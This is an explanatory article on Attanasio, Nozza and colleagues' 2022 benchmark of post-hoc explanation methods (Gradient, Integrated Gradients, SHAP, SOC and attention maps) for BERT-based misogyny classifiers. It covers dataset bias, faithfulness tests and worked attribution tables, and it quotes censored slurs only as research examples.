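# Debora Nozza and colleagues' benchmark of interpretability methods for misogyny detection

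## The 2022 study and the problem it addressed

A misogyny classifier is a model that estimates the probability that a text is misogynous. Online platforms want such models for moderation because people can't read every post. However, the score doesn't show which words produced it, and researchers have repeatedly found that hate speech classifiers give high scores to harmless sentences that mention women. Developers use explanation methods to find out which words contributed to a score, but these methods can give conflicting results for the same sentence. In *Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection* (2022), Giuseppe Attanasio, Debora Nozza, Eliana Pastor and Dirk Hovy compared four such methods on English and Italian text and asked which could be trusted. As far as they knew, theirs was the first such benchmark for misogyny classifiers built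 on the Transformer, the type of neural network behind most current language models.

### How BERT becomes a misogyny classifier

Both classifiers in the study started from versions of BERT, a Transformer that Google researchers released in 2018. As Devlin, Chang and colleagues explain in *BERT* (2018), the model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000. A common word is usually one token, while a rarer word is split into several. In the 2022 study, the slur p*ssy became two tokens. Each token enters the network as a list of numbers called an embedding. Each layer then updates every token's numbers by mixing in information from the tokens on both sides of it. The attention weights determine how much each token contributes to that mixture, and an attention map displays them in a grid.

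Training has two stages. In pre-training, Devlin and colleagues picked 15% of the tokens in a large body of books and Wikipedia articles, hid most of them, and trained the network to predict the originals. This needs no human labels. In the second stage, fine-tuning, a developer adds one output layer and continues the training on labelled examples of a particular task. For classification, BERT places a special token in front of every text, and the final vector for that token, $C$, represents the text as a whole. The output layer multiplies $C$ by a weight matrix $W$ with one row per class, and the softmax function turns the results into probabilities that add up to 1:

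$$P = \mathrm{softmax}(C W^{\top})$$

In the smaller of the two original BERT models, $C$ has 768 entries, so with two classes (misogynous and not) $W$ has 1,536 weights, compared with 110 million in the whole network. Fine-tuning adjusts both the pretrained weights and $W$, so a few thousand labelled tweets can change how the network processes any word they contain, including "woman".

### What an explanation is, and when it is a good one

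A post-hoc explanation is an explanation computed for a model that has already been trained. In the 2022 study, each explanation gives every token an attribution score, which is positive if the token pushed the prediction towards the misogynous class and negative if it pushed the prediction away. The paper's first example is "You are a smart woman", which the English classifier labels misogynous. Two of the study's four methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, disagree about the word "woman". SHAP gives it a score of 0.78 and gives no other word a score above zero. Integrated Gradients gives it −0.20, which would mean that the word made the misogynous label less likely. A developer who wants to repair the classifier needs a way to choose between these explanations.

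Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two standards for that choice, and Attanasio and colleagues adopted both. Plausibility is how well an explanation matches the reason people expect, and in the 2022 study those people are the authors themselves. Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what drove the model's prediction. An explanation can have either property without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing explanation that has little to do with how the model reached the prediction. They think this may be the worst case, since the judge will act on the explanation. They also rule out human judgement as a measure of faithfulness, because anyone who could tell by eye whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the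 explanation.

The erasure test avoids this problem. The tester deletes a token, runs the model again and records the change in the predicted probability. A faithful method should give its largest scores to the tokens whose removal changes the probability most. Deleting "woman" from the sentence above lowers the probability of misogyny by 0.48, while deleting any other word changes it by about 0.01 at most, so SHAP does better on the test here. The test relies on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the linearity assumption, that each part of the input contributes independently of the rest. They describe the assumption without endorsing it, and words in a sentence often depend on each other. There is no agreed replacement for the test. According to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), validating faithfulness remains an open problem, because every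 available test is a proxy with its own assumptions and the conclusions can vary between tasks and models.

### Where misleading word cues come from

The training tweets come from two shared tasks, competitions in which research teams build systems for the same dataset. Elisabetta Fersini, Debora Nozza and Paolo Rosso organised these Automatic Misogyny Identification (AMI) tasks in 2018 and 2020 as part of Evalita, an evaluation campaign for Italian language technology. In *AMI @ EVALITA2020*, Fersini, Nozza and Rosso (2020) define a misogynous text as one that expresses hatred towards women in particular, whether by insult, sexual harassment, threats of violence, stereotype, objectification or denial of male responsibility. Because the target matters more than the vocabulary, a tweet that calls a male footballer a b*tch is non-misogynous under this scheme.

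To learn that distinction, a classifier needs many examples on both sides of it, and the way the organisers gathered tweets made these harder to obtain. Fersini, Nozza and Rosso (2018) describe three methods in *Overview of the Evalita 2018 Task on Automatic Misogyny Identification (AMI)*. They searched Twitter for keywords, including slurs such as wh*re; they monitored the accounts of likely victims, such as well-known feminists; and they downloaded the past tweets of users who had declared their hatred of women on their profiles. They then selected tweets in which keywords occurred together, and six experts helped to label them. A collection gathered this way is bound to over-represent slurs and words for women.

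Focused sampling was reasonable because abusive tweets are rare. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of all tweets are abusive, so a random sample would have given the annotators almost none to find. In the English AMI training data, 45% of the tweets are misogynous. But focused sampling ties the search words and topics to the labels. Wiegand and colleagues demonstrate the problem with another Twitter dataset, which contains many sexist remarks about female football commentators. They trained a classifier on it and ran it on 500 further tweets that mentioned football or sport. The classifier labelled 70% of them abusive, but Wiegand and colleagues checked them by hand and found that at most about 5% were. "Football" had become a misleading word cue, a word that the model treats as evidence for or against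 abuse only because of how the training data was collected.

In *Is My Model Biased?*, Godoy and Tommasel (2021) measured the skew directly in the English AMI tweets of 2018. About 76% of the uses of b*tch fell in misogynous tweets and 18% in the others. They also trained a random forest, a much simpler classifier than BERT, and had it classify texts consisting of a single word. It gave the stem of "female" a 0.92 probability of misogyny and the stem of "lady" 0.91, compared with 1.00 for b*tch. Unlike a slur, "lady" is no evidence of hostility, and a classifier that scores such words this high will flag sentences like "Girl, I adore you", an example from Attanasio (2022) in *Dissecting Deep Language Models*. Godoy and Tommasel also found that, of the five words with the most lopsided counts, only b*tch was among the five that scored highest on their own, so counting words in the training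 data is a poor guide to which words a trained model relies on.

### The template test of 2019

A classifier has unintended bias if it performs better on texts containing some identity terms, words such as "gay" or "woman" that name a group of people, than on texts containing others. This definition comes from *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* by Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017). Their early classifiers for toxic comments had given "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high score. Ordinary test data are poorly suited to detecting this bias because each term appears in different contexts. Dixon and colleagues instead wrote sentences with a gap and put every identity term into the same gap, so that any difference in error rates between terms would be due to the terms themselves.

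Nozza, Volpetti and Fersini (2019), in *Unintended Bias in Misogyny Detection*, applied the method to misogyny detection, where they knew of no earlier attempt to measure or reduce unintended bias. For identity terms, they took synonyms of "woman" from a thesaurus, added plurals, and dropped any that occurred fewer than three times in the AMI tweets. The templates came in hostile and harmless versions: "[term] should be killed" or "[term] should be protected", "hit [term]" or "appreciate [term]", "filthy [term]" or "amazing [term]". Filling in the terms produced 1,464 sentences, half of them misogynous, with every term in the same contexts.

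Nozza and colleagues tested a model built on the Universal Sentence Encoder rather than BERT. The encoder is a Transformer that converts a whole sentence into one vector, and they trained a single-layer network on its output with the English AMI tweets. The model reached 72% accuracy, two points higher than the winner of the 2018 competition. They then computed its AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random misogynous text above a random non-misogynous one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.717 on real test tweets but only 0.634 on the templates, even though the templates include sentences as explicit as one saying that women should be killed.

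To see how evenly the errors fell across terms, they used a measure from Dixon and colleagues, the equality difference. For false positives, the harmless texts that a model flags, it is

$$\sum_{t \in T} \left| \mathrm{FPR} - \mathrm{FPR}_t \right|$$

where $\mathrm{FPR}$ is the false-positive rate over all template sentences, $\mathrm{FPR}_t$ the rate over those with the term $t$, and $T$ the set of terms. Zero means that every term has the same rate. The original model averaged 17.49. Nozza and colleagues retrained it with extra non-misogynous tweets that contained the most skewed terms, balanced by tweet length, and the figure fell to 8.80. With an equal number of randomly chosen extra tweets it fell to 12.18, so a good part of the gain came simply from having more data. The AUC on the templates hardly moved, from 0.634 to 0.644, and on real tweets it slipped to 0.700. Retraining had evened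 out the errors between one word for women and another, but the model was barely better at telling a friendly sentence about women from a violent one.

In 2020 the AMI organisers made a template test an official part of the competition, with 1,908 Italian sentences built on terms such as *moglie* (wife) and *fidanzata* (girlfriend). Fersini and colleagues report that around 39% of the predictions for *nonna* (grandmother) were wrong, which they attribute to it being an unusual target.

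Templates work for terms that the tester already suspects, but they don't help when a classifier flags a tweet for no obvious reason. A per-word explanation would be useful in that case, provided it is faithful.

### The design of the 2022 study

Attanasio and colleagues considered only methods that explain single predictions, leaving out those that describe a model's overall behaviour. They also limited the study to post-hoc methods, excluding models that are interpretable by design because few practical language applications use them. The four methods in the benchmark were Gradient, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and Sampling-and-Occlusion (SOC). The team also examined attention maps, since researchers disagree about whether attention weights explain anything.

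Nozza and colleagues fine-tuned one BERT model per language, with three passes through the training tweets and extra weight for the rarer class. The English data came from AMI 2018 and the Italian data from AMI 2020.

| | English | Italian |
|---|---|---|
| Training tweets | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Test tweets | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Misogynous share of training tweets | 45% | 47% |
| Macro-F1 on test tweets | 68.78 | 79.79 |

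A model's F1 score for a class combines the share of texts it assigns to that class correctly with the share of the class's texts that it finds. Macro-F1 is the average of the scores for the two classes, with a maximum of 100.

The English classifier is weak. Its false-positive rate on the test tweets is 0.49, so it flags about half of those that are not misogynous. Together with the macro-F1, this rate implies that the classifier correctly flags roughly 420 of the 460 misogynous tweets and wrongly flags about 265 of the 540 others, so nearly four in ten of the tweets it flags are not misogynous. BERT is probably not the main cause, as the best English entry of 2018 reached an accuracy of only 0.704, against 0.844 for the best Italian one. The 2018 *Overview* also shows that the types of misogyny appear in different proportions in the English training and test tweets. General slurring of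 women makes up 57% of the misogynous tweets in training and 31% in the test set, where stereotypes and claims of male superiority are far more common.

A classifier that makes many errors is convenient for studying misleading cues. It may also make the explanation methods look better than they are, because a model that relies on single words is easier to explain word by word than one that uses context well.

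Nozza and colleagues explained predictions on real tweets from the test sets, which they reworded to protect the writers' privacy. They did this to check whether correct predictions had sensible reasons and to trace the source of wrong ones. They used hand-written sentences to probe for particular biases. The paper gives scores for seven texts: two English tweets and five hand-written sentences, two of which are in Italian.

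Attanasio and colleagues conclude that SHAP and SOC give plausible and faithful explanations, and they recommend both methods for explaining misogyny classifiers. They judge Gradient, Integrated Gradients and attention maps unreliable for this purpose.

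## How the methods score each word

The four methods disagree because they measure different things. Gradient and Integrated Gradients use derivatives of the network's output. SHAP and SOC ignore the network's internals, change the words and record how the output responds. The full scores for "You are a smart woman", which the English classifier wrongly labels misogynous, look like this:

| Word | Change in probability if deleted | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | SHAP | SOC |
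|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You | −0.001 | 0.11 | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| are | +0.011 | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.14 | −0.13 |
| a | 0.000 | 0.09 | −0.09 | −0.04 | 0.03 |
| smart | +0.008 | 0.25 | −0.35 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| woman | −0.476 | 0.27 | −0.20 | 0.78 | 0.52 |

Only the first column of numbers contains changes in probability. As Attanasio explains in his thesis, the team reduced each method's raw output to one number per token, averaging over the dimensions of the embedding where necessary. They then divided each number by the sum of the absolute values for the whole text. A SHAP score of 0.78 therefore means that "woman" has 78% of the total, not that it has a bigger effect than SOC's 0.52 indicates. The absolute values in the Gradient and SOC columns add up to only about 0.8, probably because the published table leaves out the special tokens that BERT adds at the start and end of every text.

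### Gradient

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) wanted to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on a classifier. Near any particular image, a linear function approximates the classifier's output well. The weights of that function are the derivatives of the output with respect to the pixels, so a small change to a pixel with a large weight changes the output a lot.

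In text, the numbers in the embeddings take the place of pixels. Let $e_{ik}$ be the $k$-th of the $d$ numbers in the embedding of token $i$, and $F$ the model's output for the misogynous class. Before the scores are rescaled, the score of token $i$ is

$$g_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\left|\frac{\partial F}{\partial e_{ik}}\right|$$

This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, so Gradient is the cheapest of the four methods.

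Attanasio and colleagues seem to have missed that taking the absolute value rules out negative Gradient scores. They computed the scores with the default settings of Captum, an open-source library of explanation methods. Captum's documentation and source code show that its gradient method returns absolute values unless the user switches them off. All 39 Gradient scores in the 2022 paper are positive. Attanasio and colleagues read a positive score as a push towards the misogynous class, and they found the Gradient explanation of an Italian sentence hard to interpret because every score was positive. The scores can rank tokens by sensitivity, but they don't show whether a token pushes towards or away from the misogynous class.

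Switching off the absolute value alone wouldn't fix this, because the average of the signed derivatives describes what happens if all 768 numbers in an embedding rise by the same small amount, which corresponds to no change of wording. A more common remedy is to multiply each derivative by the corresponding number in the embedding, which estimates the effect of shrinking the embedding to zero. In their paper on *ferret*, a software library for comparing explanations, Attanasio, Pastor and colleagues (2022) showed both versions for a sentiment classifier applied to the sentence "Great movie for a great nap!". The plain scores were again all positive, while the multiplied ones had both signs. However, the multiplied scores still weren't a faithful explanation, because they ranked the tokens almost in the reverse order of their effect when deleted (a rank correlation of −0.81).

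Another weakness of Gradient is that it describes only very small changes. It scores "smart" at 0.25 and "woman" at 0.27, although deleting "woman" changes the probability about sixty times as much as deleting "smart". This can happen because the output may be sensitive to a slight shift in the embedding of "smart" but barely change when the word is deleted. A developer looking for the cause of a false alarm needs to know the effect of deleting a word.

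### Integrated Gradients

A gradient can be badly misleading even for a network with a single input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The output rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays flat. At $x=2$ the derivative is zero, so Gradient gives the input no credit, even though increasing it from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

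Their solution is to start from a neutral baseline $x'$, move in a straight line to the actual input $x$, and add up the gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. The scores always add up to the change in the output, $F(x) - F(x')$, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness.

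A computer approximates the integral by taking the gradient at points along the path. The defaults in Captum's *Integrated Gradients* documentation, which the 2022 study used, are 50 points and a baseline of zeros. Sundararajan and colleagues also recommend an all-zero embedding for text because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. They concede that the zero vector isn't a valid input to a text network.

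Because the scores measure a difference from the baseline, they are easy to interpret only if the model's output at the baseline is close to zero. Sundararajan and colleagues tell developers to check this. Attanasio and colleagues don't report such a check, and judging by their scores, the English classifier would probably have failed it. The five scores for "You are a smart woman" add up to −0.63. Rescaling can't change the sign of a sum, so if completeness held in their implementation, the output for the misogynous class was higher at the blank baseline than for the sentence. The sum is negative for all five English texts in the paper, including a tweet to which the model gives a 0.90 probability of misogyny. The Italian scores add up to −0.30 for a text with a probability of 0.03 and to +0.20 for one with a probability of 0.97, as expected if the output at the Italian baseline lies between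 the outputs for those two texts.

On this reading, the −0.20 for "woman" helps explain why the sentence scored lower than a string of blank embeddings, which is not what users of the method want to know. The team describes the Integrated Gradients results as difficult to interpret, and the baseline may well be the reason. Running the method again from a baseline that the classifier labels harmless would test this.

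### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, take their scores from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payoff among players who earned it together. Here the players are the words and the payoff is the model's output. Let $N$ be the set of $n$ words, and $v(S)$ the output when only the words in $S$ are visible. The Shapley value of word $i$ is

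$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\Big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\Big]$$

The bracket is the amount that word $i$ adds once the words in $S$ are visible. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly those words come before $i$. The Shapley value is thus the word's average contribution over all orderings.

Take the two-word text "smart woman", with invented probabilities of misogyny: 0.30 when both words are hidden, 0.25 when only "smart" is visible, 0.80 when only "woman" is visible, and 0.70 for the full text. There are two orders. If "woman" comes first, it raises the probability from 0.30 to 0.80; if it comes second, from 0.25 to 0.70. Its value is the average of the two:

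$$\phi_{\text{woman}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.80-0.30) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.70-0.25) = 0.475$$

The same calculation gives "smart" a value of −0.075. The values add up to 0.40, the difference between the model's outputs for the full text and the empty one. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They proved that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of scores, only Shapley values combine local accuracy with two other properties: an absent feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when a change to the model increases that feature's contribution.

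The erasure test would give "woman" 0.45, because it measures only the last step, when every other word is already present. That is close to the word's Shapley value, but the two scores can differ widely when words duplicate each other. In a text of two slurs, for example, either one alone might raise the probability from 0.10 to 0.90, and adding the other might change nothing. Deleting one slur would then have no effect, so the erasure test would give both a score of zero, while each would have a Shapley value of 0.40.

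Shapley values and Integrated Gradients can also disagree when both are computed correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, evaluated at 1 and 3 with a baseline of zero for both. Integrated Gradients assigns all the credit to the smaller input, because the output equals that input all along the path from the baseline. The Shapley value splits the credit equally, because the output stays at zero until both inputs have changed. They consider the choice between these answers partly subjective.

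The computation needed for exact Shapley values grows quickly with the length of a text, since five words have 32 subsets and 30 words have more than a billion. The 2022 study therefore used an approximation called Partition SHAP, which arranges the words in a tree of nested groups. The SHAP library's text tool supplies the tree by default. The method divides the credit between the largest groups, then between the groups inside each of those, and so on down the tree. According to the SHAP documentation, this produces a variant called Owen values, and with a balanced tree the computing time grows only with the square of the number of words.

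This saving makes the method less thorough, because it compares a word with whole blocks of the surrounding text and skips many other combinations. According to the documentation for SHAP's *Partition explainer*, credit can also stay with a group of words if the permitted number of model runs is used up early, but this is acceptable for text, where it makes sense to credit neighbouring words together. It is a drawback for someone looking for a single misleading word, though hardly in a sentence of five words.

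All versions of SHAP also need a rule for what to give the model in place of a hidden word. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the average output over everything the hidden words could have been, given the visible ones. Practical versions usually simplify this by treating the words as independent. The model then classifies fragments unlike anything in its training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that such inputs could distort the scores.

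### Sampling-and-Occlusion

SOC builds on a simpler technique, occlusion, which replaces a word with a meaningless padding token and records how far the output falls. This is almost the same as the erasure test. Xisen Jin and colleagues, who introduced SOC in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution* (2019), object that the result depends on all the other words in the sentence. They want a score for the word itself, so they repeat the measurement in many contexts and take the average:

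$$\phi(p) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\Big[s\big(x^{(k)}\big) - s\big(x^{(k)}_{-p}\big)\Big]$$

Here $p$ is the word, $s$ is the model's output, $x^{(k)}$ is the $k$-th version of the sentence with new neighbours around $p$, and $x^{(k)}_{-p}$ is that same version with padding in place of $p$. A language model chooses the new neighbours so that the sentences stay fairly natural. To score "woman", the procedure might produce "You are a lovely woman" and "He is a tall woman", measure how much the output changes when padding replaces "woman" in each, and average the differences. Jin and colleagues note that a Shapley value could replace occlusion inside the average.

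Attanasio and colleagues ran the code that Brendan Kennedy and colleagues released with *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020). Kennedy's team used SOC to study classifiers that are too sensitive to group names such as "Jews" and "gay", as the *Reproducibility Report* (2021) on that work describes. SOC averages over contexts, which suits that purpose because a word that raises the classifier's output in many kinds of sentences is likely to cause false positives in many of them.

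SOC is less suitable for explaining a prediction that depends on one particular combination of words. If "woman" raised the probability only after "smart", replacing "smart" would weaken the measured effect. The scores also vary with the number of samples, the number of neighbours replaced and the replacement words the language model generates. Because each term in the average measures the effect of erasing text, SOC has a built-in advantage when faithfulness is also measured by erasure.

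### What attention maps contain

Attention weights are part of BERT's own computation, so they cost nothing extra to obtain. Each layer has several attention heads that work in parallel. A head turns the vector at every position into a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, and the head's resulting output for $i$, are

$$a_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad z_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\,v_j$$

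where $d_k$ is the length of a key. Each row of an attention map holds the weights $a_{ij}$ for one position $i$ and adds up to 1. The version of BERT in the study has 12 layers of 12 heads, which makes 144 maps for every sentence.

These weights differ from attribution scores in two ways. They are never negative and don't refer to a particular class, so they can't indicate whether a token made the misogynous label more or less likely. And after several layers, the vector at the position of "woman" already contains information from the other words, so a large weight on that position isn't necessarily a large weight on the word.

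Attanasio and colleagues also tried two alternatives from Gino Brunner and colleagues (2020). One of them, effective attention, removes any part of the attention weights that cancels out when the head multiplies them by the value vectors. In most of their experiments, the team saw no difference from ordinary attention. This is expected for short texts, because weights can cancel only if the value vectors are linearly dependent. A five-word text has seven value vectors of 64 numbers each (five for the words and two for special tokens), and these are almost never linearly dependent.

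Hidden Token Attribution replaces the weights with gradients, which measure how strongly each original embedding influences the vector at each position in a later layer. It therefore accounts for the mixing, but it stops at a hidden layer and has no direct connection to the predicted label.

For "You are a smart woman", Attanasio and colleagues published attention maps for heads 1 and 3 in layers 3 and 10. In layer 3, head 1 puts heavy weight on "a" from every position, but head 3 does not. In layer 10, head 1's weights form a block around "smart" and "woman". Hidden Token Attribution produces a diagonal in the lower layers because each token contributes mainly to its own vector. In the upper layers, "smart" and "woman" both contribute strongly to every position. Neither the attention maps nor Hidden Token Attribution singles out "woman". Hidden Token Attribution's pairing of the two words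 resembles their Gradient scores of 0.25 and 0.27, and both methods use gradients.

The paper's appendix has a second set of maps, for an Italian sentence that begins with the interjection *p*rca p*ttana* (literally "pig sl*t"). The classifier wrongly labels it non-misogynous. The team again found nothing useful in the maps, yet they report that attention in layer 10 concentrates on the decisive word, *p*rca*, and that deleting it raises the probability of misogyny by 0.947. However, a reader couldn't tell from the maps that layer 10 should be trusted over layer 3, or that the word was lowering the probability.

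### Whether attention can serve as an explanation

Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017 that attention weights give an incomplete picture, because a token can also influence a network's output by other routes. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace tested the idea in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), mostly on recurrent networks, an older design that reads text in sequence. They found that attention weights correlated only weakly with gradients and with the effect of deleting words. They could also replace the weights for a given text with very different ones and get nearly the same prediction, which suggested that the original weights were not the reason for it.

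Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019). They objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each text, although a real model produces its weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model. When they trained whole models to reach similar predictions with different attention, this was harder than altering the weights text by text, and the resulting weights were less useful to a simple second model than the original ones. They also argued that an alternative explanation doesn't make the first one wrong. The dispute is therefore partly about definitions, since Jain and Wallace expected a faithful explanation to be more or less unique and Wiegreffe and Pinter did not.

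In *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), Jasmijn Bastings and Katja Filippova shifted the discussion to what the user wants. They argue that if the user wants to know which input words mattered for a prediction, methods designed for that purpose, such as gradients and occlusion, are the obvious choice, because attention weights describe only one step inside the network. A developer debugging a misogyny classifier wants to know which words mattered.

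Attanasio and colleagues side with the critics and discourage using attention to explain BERT-based misogyny classifiers. Their attention maps are weak evidence for such a general conclusion. They published maps from four of the 144 heads for each of two sentences, said that other examples looked similar, and never converted attention into one score per word that could go through the erasure test. They also didn't try methods that combine the weights of all the layers, so whether some combination of all 144 maps would identify "woman" remains untested in the study. The maps do show that a person who inspects one or two heads, as people commonly do, can find support for almost any explanation. The advice is sound for that practice, but the stronger reasons for it are that attention weights have no sign and that each position mixes information from other words.

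Developers can also train attention weights to match human judgements. Binny Mathew and colleagues did so with HateXplain (2021), a dataset of 20,148 English posts that Attanasio and colleagues later included in ferret. Annotators marked the words that justified each hateful or offensive label, and Mathew's team penalised BERT during training when its attention weights differed from those annotations. This training targets plausibility, but a model could learn to match the annotations and still base its prediction on other information, so the trained weights would need an erasure test as much as any others.

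## Which explanations were faithful and which were plausible

Attanasio and colleagues judged the explanations one text at a time, checking plausibility against their own expectations and faithfulness with the erasure test. They left outside annotators to future work and didn't combine the results into an overall score for each method, so readers can check the conclusions only against the seven texts in the paper.

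"Plausible" means different things for those texts. For tweets with slurs, Nozza and colleagues expected high scores on the words that would make a person call the tweet misogynous. "You are a smart woman" has no such words. They called a high score for "woman" plausible there because earlier research had found that similar classifiers were biased by that word. This expectation is about the model rather than the text, and ordinary annotators couldn't supply it because they would mark no words in a friendly sentence as misogynous.

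The paper is also inconsistent about gradients. The team describes them as "commonly considered faithful", because they directly measure how the output changes with the input, and proposes the erasure test only for the other methods. But in the discussion, the team also compares Gradient and Integrated Gradients with the deletion results and concludes that gradient-based methods are unfaithful. Gradient does better on deletion than this conclusion suggests.

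### Two tweets with slurs

The English classifier gives the tweet "You p*ssy boy" a 0.78 probability of misogyny. The correct label is non-misogynous, because the target is male. BERT splits the slur into "pu" and a second piece, and the paper scores them separately:

| Token | Change in probability if deleted | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | SHAP | SOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| You | −0.003 | 0.11 | 0.26 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
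| pu | −0.002 | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.52 | 0.03 |
| (second piece) | −0.356 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.51 |
| boy | +0.008 | 0.18 | −0.60 | −0.17 | −0.14 |

Attanasio and colleagues call the explanations faithful because deleting either piece lowers the probability. But deleting "pu" lowers it by only 0.002, and SHAP gives that piece its largest score. SOC gives most weight to the other piece, which affects the prediction more. This difference may not matter to a developer, who wants to know about the whole word. The two pieces together receive 0.80 from SHAP and 0.54 from SOC. The team kept the scores separate because researchers disagree on whether averaging the scores of word pieces is meaningful. The paper doesn't report the effect of deleting the whole slur.

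The scores for "boy" show how an explanation can be plausible without being very faithful. Three methods score the word negatively, as the authors expected, since it identifies a male target. Integrated Gradients gives it 60% of the total. Yet deleting "boy" raises the probability by less than one percentage point, so the word has little effect on the classifier's output, although it should have changed the answer.

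The other tweet is misogynous, and the classifier correctly gives it a probability of 0.90. Deleting b*tch lowers that probability by 0.134, while deleting s*ck or d*ck changes it by less than 0.01. SHAP nevertheless scores s*ck at 0.24, about half the score it gives b*tch (0.50). SOC gives d*ck 0.26, almost as much as b*tch (0.29). The team accepts that the explanations are faithful for b*tch but not for the other two words.

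That concession may overstate the reliability of the erasure test. The classifier still gives the tweet a probability of about 0.77 after b*tch is deleted, so the remaining words are enough for it to flag the tweet. If s*ck and d*ck duplicate each other, the erasure test will miss both because deleting only one changes little, and the importance that SHAP and SOC assign them could be correct. The paper doesn't test deleting both words at once, which would settle the question.

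### Ann and David in the kitchen

Two of the team's hand-written sentences differ only in a name. The classifier gives "Ann is in the kitchen" a 0.53 probability of misogyny, just enough to flag it, and "David is in the kitchen" only 0.14. In each cell below, the figure for the Ann sentence comes before the figure for the David sentence:

| Token | Change in probability if deleted | Gradient | Integrated Gradients | SHAP | SOC |
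|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann / David | −0.404 / −0.010 | 0.25 / 0.19 | −0.15 / −0.36 | 0.27 / −0.29 | 0.28 / −0.25 |
| is | +0.154 / +0.080 | 0.16 / 0.18 | 0.18 / 0.14 | −0.31 / −0.38 | −0.19 / −0.11 |
| in | +0.127 / −0.013 | 0.08 / 0.09 | 0.12 / 0.09 | −0.15 / −0.19 | −0.06 / −0.03 |
| the | −0.126 / −0.058 | 0.10 / 0.09 | −0.33 / −0.25 | −0.01 / −0.05 | 0.10 / 0.04 |
| kitchen | −0.243 / −0.067 | 0.21 / 0.28 | −0.22 / −0.17 | 0.27 / 0.09 | 0.07 / 0.05 |

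SHAP and SOC, the methods the team recommends, do well on "Ann", both giving the name a high positive score. SHAP gives "kitchen" the same score, which Attanasio and colleagues interpret as a sign that the classifier has learned a stereotype.

The scores for "David" are harder to justify. Deleting either name leaves the same fragment, "is in the kitchen", with a probability of about 0.13. Adding "Ann" raises this to 0.53, while adding "David" leaves it almost unchanged. Yet SHAP and SOC give "David" −0.29 and −0.25, which implies that the name makes the sentence less likely to be flagged. The deletions suggest a bias against "Ann", but a developer who trusted these scores might look for a bias in favour of men's names instead.

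SHAP may be right by its own definition, which compares the sentence with a text whose words are all hidden. Its scores for the David sentence add up to a clearly negative number, so the classifier must give the hidden text a higher probability than the sentence. "David" may well lower the probability relative to the hidden text, even though it doesn't lower it relative to the same sentence without a name. Rescaling also makes the score look more important than it is, since no deletion changes this sentence's probability by more than 0.08.

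The pair is also evidence against the erasure test's assumption that tokens act independently. Deleting "kitchen" lowers the probability by 0.243 in the sentence with "Ann" and by 0.067 in the one with "David". Part of that gap arises because probabilities near zero have less room to fall. But this can't explain "in", whose deletion raises the probability for one sentence and slightly lowers it for the other.

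One pair is not enough to show whether the methods explain sentences about women and men equally well. Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues (2025), in *Gender Bias in Explainability*, tested this with larger sets, including 1,610 pairs of sentences that differed only in gendered words. They applied six methods, among them Gradient, Integrated Gradients and SHAP, to four BERT-based models and GPT-2. Each method's faithfulness could differ significantly between the male and female versions, even when the training data were balanced.

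### Ranking the four methods

The paper's printed numbers are enough for a rough ranking. The figures below are calculated from those numbers rather than reported by Attanasio and colleagues, and they rest on a tiny sample.

| Method | Texts (of 7) where the largest score is on the most influential token | Influential tokens (of 14) with the correct sign | Kendall's τ for the Ann sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
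| Gradient | 6 | 9 | 0.6 |
| SOC | 6 | 14 | 0.8 |
| SHAP | 5 | 12 | 0.9 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2 | 4 | −0.4 |

The largest score is the largest in absolute size, and the most influential token is the one whose deletion changes the probability most. The column on signs covers the 14 tokens whose deletion changes the probability by at least 0.05. Kendall's τ is the share of pairs that two rankings place in the same order minus the share they place in the opposite order, so it runs from −1 to 1. It suits the Ann sentence because every deletion there has a sizeable effect. In most of the other texts, the majority of deletions barely change the probability, so their order is probably noise.

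Integrated Gradients is clearly the worst. It finds the most influential token in two of the seven texts, and picking one token at random from each text would find it in about 1.3.

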